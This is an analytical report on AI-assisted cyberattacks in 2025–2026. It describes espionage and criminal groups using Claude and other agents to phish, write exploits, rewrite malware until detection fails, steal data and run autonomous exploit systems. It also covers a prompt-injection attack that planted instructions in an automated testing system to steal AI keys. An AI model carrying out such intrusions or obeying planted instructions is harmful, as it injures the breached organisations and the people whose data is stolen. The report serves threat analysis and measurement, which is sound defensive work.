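The first involved a suspected Russian espionage group, one of whose members used the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group's targets were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and included ministries, embassies and military drone makers. AI workflows registered web addresses for the group, sent its phishing emails and tracked who fell for them. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks. The human operators chose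 each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

In one of those workflows, agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware, and if so rewrote it until the products no longer did. Spies have always had to replace tools that defenders have learned to detect, and the work this took was one of the few penalties defenders could impose. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", rebuild their tools faster than defenders can produce new detections.

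The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The total number of victims is less clear, because Anthropic's figure of more than 20 organisations includes some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20. In 2025, CyberScoop had also reported that GTG-1002 breached at least 30 organisations, although that was the number it had targeted.

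Criminals used similar methods to make money. Anthropic found several sets of accounts that it suspects belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it. One suspected affiliate, a French speaker, had built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code by mistake. Another broke into a software provider and then took data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work in that operation, which also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

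Another of these intrusions went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often did not understand the networks they were robbing and left the details to the AI. They still took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Some of their claims about themselves may be boasts, such as that they could control the charging current of electric cars at the homes of an energy company's customers.

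The third case involved Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, at least two of whom were undergraduates. One of these students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group had set up what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. AI agents took apart the software of security products and network appliances, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tried them on copies in the group's own laboratory. When an exploit failed, the agents changed it and tried again, and some of this work continued while the students were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

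Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen worked, but the group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It also targeted about fifty organisations, and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It is unclear whom the group was working for, if anyone. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of the material gathered matched the priorities of state intelligence. But the only networks its members broke into by hand belonged to victims inside China, which would be unusual for foreign spies.

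The last of the four was a lone French-speaking activist, who in the spring of 2026 attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, and companies that supplied their software. The activist used stolen AI accounts throughout. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. Other agents studied the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The activist breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted.

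The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management service, including some that gave people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of rows from these and older thefts, and put it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Anthropic stresses that one person built all of it.

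### Does skill still identify an attacker?

Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators used to assume that a government was probably paying for an attack if it used custom tools and previously unknown flaws against dozens of victims at once, while clumsy attacks suggested amateurs. The activist's case is the best evidence of the change, since a few years ago an investigator who saw only the results might have suspected an intelligence service.

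Anthropic could still learn a good deal about all four sets of attackers from their languages, choice of targets and mistakes. For instance, AI had made the French speaker among the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates much more productive but no more careful, and this person had exposed the address of one of their own servers. The students had some training, so they are a weaker example of amateurs doing professional work than the word "undergraduates" suggests. Because Anthropic selected the most striking cases, they don't show how often an unskilled person using an agent makes any progress.

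The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none of the intrusions involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which probably did help. Timing may also be part of the explanation, since Mythos was released only in April 2026 and some of the cases began the previous December. Because the attackers used less capable models, denying them access to the strongest ones would not have stopped these intrusions.

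Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and lets one person run more of them, so victims who were once not worth the trouble become worth attacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". That is mostly fair, because the attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. But the students and the activist also had zero-days, flaws that nobody else knew about, and cheap zero-days would be a serious change even if each one were of a familiar type.

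### Attacks without a person in the loop

Two days before Anthropic's September report, Google described a case its own investigators had worked on. A suspected criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up agents there, using little more than an AI coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). But eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end.

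Ten weeks later, Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". It monitors widely used software for security fixes. When a fix comes out, it compares the old code with the new to identify the flaw, then writes an exploit and launches it. A company that left a fix uninstalled for three weeks would be an easy victim. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that the attackers had been targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education.

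No one approved this attack, whereas GTG-1002's operators had to approve each of theirs. "Without a human in the loop" describes only the intrusion, because people had built the system and someone had to supply it with access to AI models. Google's evidence about who these people were is limited to Russian-language comments in the code, and Google has not named a group or a government.

A model's unreliability seems to matter less in this kind of attack. GTG-1002 was spying on chosen targets, so a false report could waste its time or mislead it. An attacker who will take any website can let the system fail on most of them and use the ones it gets into. Much of the output is bad. According to the same Google findings, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most were probably written by AI, and most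 did not work. Tools like exploit_agent also leave plenty of traces, because their makers have chosen speed over stealth.

By late November, governments were also reporting attacks by AI agents. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency had confirmed five, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those breached their targets but caused no major disruption. The agency doesn't know who was responsible. Italy's incident response team said that in cases it had observed directly, agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours.

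Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools. The security firm TrendAI analysed three more such campaigns, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In December the AI search company Perplexity said it had blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to steal its cloud credentials. Related attacks reportedly succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

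These later cases answer part of the criticism of GTG-1002. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses that several of the attackers used. More importantly, the evidence no longer comes only from a company describing its own product. The Swiss and Italian agencies and Google's investigators saw attacks by AI agents from the victims' side, and those attacks resembled what Anthropic had described a year earlier. It is now hard to argue that the 2025 report was just a marketing stunt. But nobody outside Anthropic has publicly checked the figure of 80 to 90%, and Klein's estimate of ten people is still the only answer to Easterly's question about how much faster the group was than it would have been with ordinary tools.

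## What kinds of misuse have been identified, and how common is each?

Attackers mostly use AI to prepare attacks. The largest public study covers accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them had used Claude to write malware, and only one in fifteen had used it to move through a victim's network. Other kinds of misuse, such as AI-aided employment fraud, are known mainly from individual cases, and nobody has published what share of misuse they account for.

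No one knows what proportion of attackers use AI. The headline of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) comes from Google's John Hultquist, but it states an assumption, and "using AI" could mean anything from translating an email to running an intrusion.

### From the first email to the ransom

Phishing was one of the first criminal uses of chatbots. When Google Threat Intelligence Group surveyed English- and Russian-language criminal forums in 2025, almost every notable AI tool on offer was still advertised as helping with it. In a typical case, UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to research cryptocurrency and write phishing lures, some of them in Spanish. Other attackers have asked models to map the hierarchy of a company's finance or personnel department so that they could write to someone with valuable access.

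Employment fraud is a form of impersonation that can last for months. The OpenAI cases described earlier involved suspected North Korean workers applying for remote technology jobs, whose salaries help fund the regime. Anthropic's August 2025 report described people already hired by large American technology companies. They seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, and relied on it both to pass interviews and to do their jobs. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. If a model can replace much of that training, the uplift is large even without any hacking.

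Writing malware and disguising it usually go together. LONGSTREAM, a program used against Ukrainian organisations in attacks that Google links to Russia, is padded with harmless code, including 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks a model probably generated the padding so that the program would look like an ordinary administrative tool. A similar program, CANFAIL, still contains the model's notes labelling the blocks of code that do nothing.

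Attackers also use models to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Besides the cases already described, Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, collected by a Chinese reporting site between 2010 and 2016. These are meant to help the model examine code the way an experienced researcher would.

Exploitation of software vulnerabilities is rising overall. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the telecoms company Verizon found that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in its annual survey, up from 20% a year earlier.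 Neither figure separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

Attackers inside a network may ask a model for advice or have it carry out the attack. In 2025 a suspected Chinese group that had obtained login tokens for a victim's cloud systems, which it did not know well, asked Gemini how to use the tokens. By late 2026 attackers could download software that did much more of the work. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free agent framework made for security testing. Markovic writes that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

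Criminals have used Claude to help them make money from stolen data. The extortionist who attacked 17 organisations in 2025 had it read the victims' financial records and set the ransoms. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, a French speaker, sold stolen data directly to other criminals. Anthropic found this person using Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, with the cardholders' personal details and an interactive map of their addresses. The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police.

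### Malware that calls a model

Most malware contains its instructions, and antivirus products can be updated to recognise them. Since 2025, a few malware writers have left out some of the instructions and had the malware request them from an AI model while it runs on the victim's computer.

Google found the first example, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. It was designed to prompt Gemini for new ways to disguise its code, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. If this had worked, defenders would have had to recognise a different file each time. But its author had switched off the function that installed the new code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a computer. Google disabled the accounts behind it.

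The Russian military hackers whom Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard used PROMPTSTEAL against victims in Ukraine. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator. In the background, it prompted an open Chinese model for commands to list details of the computer and copy the user's documents, then ran whatever the model returned. The commands were elementary, and its developers could easily have written them themselves. They may have hoped that malware without fixed commands would be harder to detect, but the model seems to have given them little uplift.

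The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to navigate the phone's screen. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen. Gemini replies with the place to tap or swipe, and the malware imitates the gesture. ESET had seen it use this method only to avoid being closed. Google's analysts found that the operators could supply other goals, so it could in principle navigate any app. They found no copies in Google's app store, and their account mentions no victims.

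Malware of this kind stops working properly if the AI company cuts off its access. PROMPTSPY's operators had prepared for this and could send it new access keys. Another program, QUIETVAULT, avoided the problem by searching for passwords and other secrets with AI tools that victims had already installed on their own computers.

Malware that uses an AI model while running was still rare when Google listed the examples it had found in 2025. The list included four such programs. Attackers had used two of them, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, in real operations, and Google classed the other two as experimental. By the end of 2026, the agents described in the previous section were a much more serious threat. An attacker who can run an agent from a rented server has little need to put the model's instructions inside the malware.

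### Stolen access to AI

Attackers also steal access to AI models. A company that builds a product on Claude or Gemini receives an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies it as a paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the company's expense. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key, use it to get free computing power, and avoid being identified, because the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer.

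GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms. In one intrusion, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then turned to AI companies. By planting instructions in material processed by one company's automated software-testing system, the attacker obtained the system's credentials, including the company's keys for several AI developers' models. The attacker used those keys to run further attacks, then tried similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen attempts to do so failed, and Anthropic says the attacker never entered its systems.

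Stolen keys often end up with resellers, who offer cheap access to expensive models and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised discounted access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

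Espionage groups are interested in this trade too. Google saw one suspected Chinese group use tools for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and another try to automate registering premium accounts. ITPro reports that a third, which was attacking American medical facilities, ran its own model on cloud computers it had hacked.

The best evidence of the scale of AI account theft is the price of stolen accounts. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices for these accounts on criminal markets more than doubled in 2026. Demand has evidently grown, though prices would also rise if developers had become better at shutting stolen accounts down. Prices do not measure how many accounts thieves have taken.

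### What 832 banned accounts did

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published the study mentioned at the start of this section. They began with accounts that Anthropic had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity, after automated safeguards or human investigators detected the accounts. They kept the 832 whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

For each account, they summarized what the user had done and matched the methods described to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's aims at a given point (such as avoiding detection), from techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. The matching produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

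| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

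The shares add up to far more than 100% because most accounts did several of these things. The later stages of an attack make up an even smaller share when observations are counted instead of accounts. Lateral movement makes up 0.7% of observations. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, taking data out of the network and causing damage together make up less than 9%.

By contrast, Google says that attackers, like everyone else, mostly use models for research and troubleshooting. The two findings are compatible, since four-fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's sample had misused Claude Code, a programming tool, and the sample was therefore bound to contain a lot of programming. The sample also probably leans towards busier users, because someone who had only translated two phishing emails would have left little to classify.

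Claude Code can act inside a network, but hardly any of these users had it do so. Most seem to have used the agent for the sort of work that attackers had been giving to chatbots. The data ends in March 2026, before the FBI's warning about ARTEX and most of the other attacks by agents described earlier, so 6.5% is probably too low for the end of the year.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. They attribute the rise to people, including those with little or moderate skill, using Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. Better detection may also have contributed.

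Techniques changed fairly little between the two halves. Searches of victims' networks for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and other tools by 12%. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. It is surprising that such small changes moved almost a quarter of the accounts into a higher category.

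The scoring method may explain part of the increase. The 56% is the share of accounts that scored above a threshold, so if many accounts had been just below it, a few extra points each would have put them over it. The score also depends partly on how much of the requested harm the model could enable. Claude became more capable during the year, so the same request could have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. In that case, the danger would have increased even if attackers had not changed what they were doing.

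### Adding risks instead of multiplying them

Anthropic calls its score the AI Risk Enablement Score. Guru and colleagues build it from three components:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they are, what investigators already know about them, and how they try to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, from the user's requests and use of tools.
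- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, has a special meaning here. It measures how far the model could enable the harm requested and how risky the interface is, with the most points for those that allow automation, such as Claude Code.
- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators.

The three are added together. Traditional formulas for cyber risk instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack needs all of them to succeed. If a gang has no way into a freight company's network, vulnerability is zero, so the calculated risk is correctly zero however skilled or greedy the gang is.

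This example compares the two methods using invented scores. One user built working ransomware with a great deal of help from Claude but has no known victim. The other, a fairly ordinary criminal, got only a little help and disrupted a hospital. To multiply the components, we convert each to a fraction of its maximum and scale the product to a score out of 100. The hospital attacker's score is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 17.

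| User | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware builder | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Hospital attacker | 21 | 14 | 21 | 56 | 17 |

Multiplication makes the ransomware builder disappear. Addition keeps the case in view, and this is why Guru and colleagues chose it.

Both users now score 56, although only one of them has hurt anybody. The total does not show which user needs attention today, or why. It also mixes up how dangerous the attacker is with how much the AI helped. A known spy who asked only for a translation could get most of the 35 points for threat and so outscore a beginner who got real uplift from Claude. A score of 80 also does not mean twice the danger of a score of 40.

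Multiplication is still better for estimating expected losses, and *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses it to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Anthropic's score can't be used this way, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it can.

### Why technique counts missed the most dangerous account

The attackers who used the most techniques were not always the most dangerous. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that had Claude carry out most of its intrusions, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, well above the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more.

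Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so differences in the number of techniques account for about 7% of the variation in scores. The count is also a weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion to the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

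A list of techniques doesn't show how the attacker combined them. Suppose one member of the gang asks a chatbot about thirty techniques over a month and never gets into the freight company. Another sets up an agent that uses the same thirty in a single night, choosing each step based on the results of the last, and steals the customer database. The list of techniques would be the same for both people. GTG-1002 was like the second case, and ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. Anthropic is discussing how to add such behaviour with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK.

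Lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique, and better than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This is partly because of how the score is calculated. It adds points for impact when there is a real victim, and someone moving through a network has already broken into it.

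### How others classify misuse

Google also matches its cases to ATT&CK, but first separates those in which attackers used AI as a tool from those in which they targeted it. For the second group, and some of the first, it uses MITRE ATLAS, a companion catalogue for threats involving AI systems. One catalogue is not enough to describe theft of AI access, since GTG-50020 attacked AI companies in order to use their models against others. Google also labels malware "experimental" or "observed in operations", a distinction with no direct equivalent in Anthropic's score. The labels help readers avoid giving PROMPTFLUX the same weight as a program that has stolen documents in Ukraine.

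OpenAI uses Microsoft's nine categories and publishes case studies, but it does not report how often each category occurs.

Government bodies classify misuse for other purposes. The NCSC distinguishes between capable states, organised criminals and less skilled hackers to assess who will gain most from AI. The FBI's alert about ARTEX covered a single tool and the sectors attacked with it, which is information a hospital's security staff need. The US standards body NIST is more concerned with the risk a model adds. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes NIST's guidelines on misuse as taking a marginal-risk approach.

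Anthropic, Google and the FBI count different things, so their totals cannot be combined. Suppose criminals used ARTEX with a stolen Claude key to steal from a hospital. Anthropic might record one account and sixteen techniques, Google might record both an attack on an AI customer and an attack using AI, and the FBI might record one more healthcare victim.

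## How well do developers' reports measure the attacks that take place?

Developers' threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how often. Calculating a rate requires a total, which nobody has. Nobody knows what share of Claude's users, or of the world's attackers, the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study represent.

### Which way the errors push

Anthropic prefers to publish notable cases and leaves out routine ones. Its reports therefore make misuse look rarer than it is and the typical misuser look more capable.

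Better detection increases the amount of misuse that developers report, and research on misuse can improve detection. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has used their findings to adjust its automated detectors to pick up the highest-risk users. The next sample should therefore contain more high-risk accounts even if attackers' behavior does not change.

Developers' totals leave out attackers they can't see. Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Better safeguards could make this undercount worse by driving attackers to open models, because a developer would then see misuse fall on its own service while the attacks continued elsewhere.

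Without a comparison group, developers can overestimate uplift by crediting a model with all the work it did, or underestimate it by asking only whether the model's help was new.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish both alarming reports, which advertise how capable their models are, and favourable ones, which can reassure customers and regulators that the models are safe to use. These motives don't make a report false. A company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to have revealed that its product read victims' financial records to set ransoms. But the motives are a reason for caution about any judgement that outsiders can't check, such as how much of an attack the AI did.

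### How much of the rise in risk scores is real?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher, from 33.5% to 56.1%. A hypothetical example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain the whole rise.

Better detection of dangerous users could produce the published rise in their share of bans, even if attackers' behavior didn't change. Suppose 1,000 attackers use Claude in each half-year, and 335 of them are dangerous each time. In the first period, Anthropic catches a fifth of all attackers, so it bans 67 dangerous users and 133 others, and 33.5% of banned users are dangerous. In the second, it catches half of the dangerous users and still a fifth of the others, so it bans about 168 dangerous users and 133 others, and the dangerous share rises to 56%.

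Detection would have to have improved a lot in six months, and only for dangerous users, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. It could still be a large part of it, because other factors have the same effect. Investigators presumably spend the most time on the worst accounts, and the study included only accounts they knew in detail. Claude's own improvement may also have raised some scores.

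The study contains some evidence that the change is real. The growth was concentrated in the activities that the score treats as most harmful, such as stealing stored passwords from a machine the attacker has already entered. But such activity would also have looked more common if Anthropic had become better at noticing people who were active inside networks. The scores also depend little on Claude's grading of users' skill, which is one of their more doubtful components. When Guru and colleagues removed the grading, the six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed.

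Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They are probably right, but a hand-picked sample can't show it. They do show that Anthropic was finding more serious misuse by early 2026 than in the spring of 2025. Some of that increase is likely real, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### What investigators see from the victims' side

Unlike developers, companies that investigate break-ins can examine the victim's computers and see what the attacker took, but they rarely find out what the attacker asked a chatbot.

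Google's Mandiant, one of the largest firms that investigate breaches, spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. This is a judgement about causes, so attackers could still have used AI extensively. For example, if an AI agent broke into a company with a password that an employee had reused, the intrusion would still count as the result of a basic human failure.

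Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its 2026 edition includes a section on AI, and according to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in it involved uncommon techniques. The data behind that figure came from Anthropic, so it isn't independent support for the developers' view that attackers mostly use AI for familiar methods. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon eleven months of their records and later published twelve months themselves.

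Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches over the past year, 56% more than the year before. This figure is hard to interpret because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A well-written phishing email, for example, could come from a model or a person.

### Has AI increased attacks or losses?

Break-ins through software flaws, where one would expect AI to matter, have become more prominent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that they overtook stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. Verizon puts their share at 31%, close to Mandiant's 32%, and HaystackID (2026) gives 40% for a separate set of incidents that IBM investigated.

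AI is only one possible reason. Software flaws have been the most common way in among Mandiant's cases for six years running, since before ChatGPT existed. Defenders have also fallen behind on patching, and an attacker doesn't need AI to use a flaw that a company has left open for months. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that remediation rates have worsened, and Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that organisations patched more than before but could not keep up with the volume of threats.

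Figures for how quickly attackers exploit a flaw are hard to interpret. Verizon attributes a fall in this time "from months to mere hours" to attackers' use of AI, but its announcement does not compare attackers who used AI with those who didn't. Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, so exploitation began, on average, a week before the fix came out.

That average combines zero-days with n-days. Suppose attackers exploited one flaw 58 days before its fix and three others 10 days after theirs. The average is minus seven days, even though three of the four attacks came after the fix. It would fall if spies found more zero-days or if criminals used AI to attack n-days sooner. Kutscher discusses the figure mainly in connection with espionage groups that attack network equipment.

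Some of the sharpest acceleration in attacks has no obvious connection with AI, though someone who saw only the figures might well attribute it to AI. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another gang, which then does the damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first gang now installing the second gang's tools during the original break-in.

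Phishing also shows that what attackers ask chatbots for can be a poor guide to the attacks that take place. Although chatbots give attackers a lot of help with phishing, email phishing accounted for only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher attributes the decline in email phishing to better automated filters. Many criminals had switched to telephone calls, which accounted for 11%.

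IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million, and Security Management attributes the increase to the growing use of AI by attackers and defenders. It is hard to believe that attackers' use of AI contributed much. If AI-assisted breaches rose by 56% to reach one in four, their share of all breaches grew by about nine percentage points, from 16% to 25%. For that shift alone to raise the average by $1.01 million, an AI-assisted breach would have to cost about $11 million more than an ordinary one.

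Attackers are exploiting more flaws and breaches cost more, but none of these figures shows that AI is the reason. The figures are also out of date for judging AI's effect, because Verizon's and Mandiant's data describe 2025, before attackers could download capable agents and before the "marked rise" that the NCSC reported in the autumn of 2026. The next editions will be a much better test.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

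About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its makers issued emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Security companies worldwide began looking for attacks at the same time, so the case gives an idea of how well anyone can count attacks.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did. Both parts of that claim need qualifying. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's engineers knew of no way to take over a server with it and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled until an AI-assisted review raised the alarm in August 2026. For this flaw, AI's contribution was discovering that it was dangerous.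 Researchers at a company called Calif, also using AI, had by then turned the flaws into working exploits.

It is also unclear how far ahead of attackers they were. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempts at exploitation to 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that some highly skilled attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

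After the news came out, estimates of the attack's size depended on what people counted. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) give figures from each company's own sensors. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, ran servers set up only to attract attackers, and the Israeli security company Dream investigated what it believed was a Chinese operation.

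| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, by 22 October | Attempts | Millions |
| GreyNoise, 21–28 October | Attempts against its sensors | 209,276 |
| CrowdSec, 21–25 October | Internet addresses that sent attack requests | 1,187 |
| Dream, mostly 23–24 October | Firewalls breached | 24 |
| Karimi, 24 October | Decoy servers breached | 3 |
| GreyNoise, by 28 October | Successful attacks on its sensors | 2 |

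Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that on 22 October Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. These accounts don't contradict each other, because an attempt is just a request sent to a server, and one program can send thousands.

The first reports of successful attacks were retracted. The security company Sophos withdrew its report. Palo Alto Networks' research team linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP2Shell flaws on 23 October, but retracted the link two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*. By then the story had spread. The summary of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning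 Activity* (2026) attributes the break-in to PHP2Shell and mentions "signs of agentic AI use". Anyone compiling a list of AI-assisted attacks from that week's headlines would have included the break-in.

Karimi's decoys provided the first solid evidence that the attack worked outside a laboratory. He warned that the decoys were set up in a way that made the attack easier than usual, so they could not show how often it would succeed elsewhere. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, added both PHP2Shell flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. Constantin (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that the entries do not name victims or describe the evidence.

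Dream made the most serious claim. In Greig (2026), *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, the company describes an attacker who started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and breached 24. Two of those appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. CISA would not comment, and Dream sells security products, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

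Dream also found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used two Chinese AI systems, DeepSeek and Kimi. If Dream is right, no single developer could have seen everything the attacker asked for. The finding provides little evidence about uplift, because the presence of Claude Code on a computer doesn't show what the attacker used it for.

Mass break-ins had not followed by the end of October. Whittaker attributes this to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws and to the researchers' decision to keep the details mostly secret while the largest hosting companies prepared their fixes. CrowdSec likewise found that no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. Many servers remained unpatched, however, and on 23 November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack.

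By December people were asking whether the response to PHP2Shell had been an overreaction, a question Irei (2026) raises in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A count of break-ins can't answer it, because nobody knows how many servers attackers would have entered if owners had patched at the usual pace. The count may also miss quiet break-ins. In Dream's account, the attacker left a way to return on 22 of the 24 firewalls and did nothing else on them. Mandiant's median espionage case goes undetected for 122 days, so victims of a quiet break-in in late October might not find out until the end of February.

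### What better measurement would need

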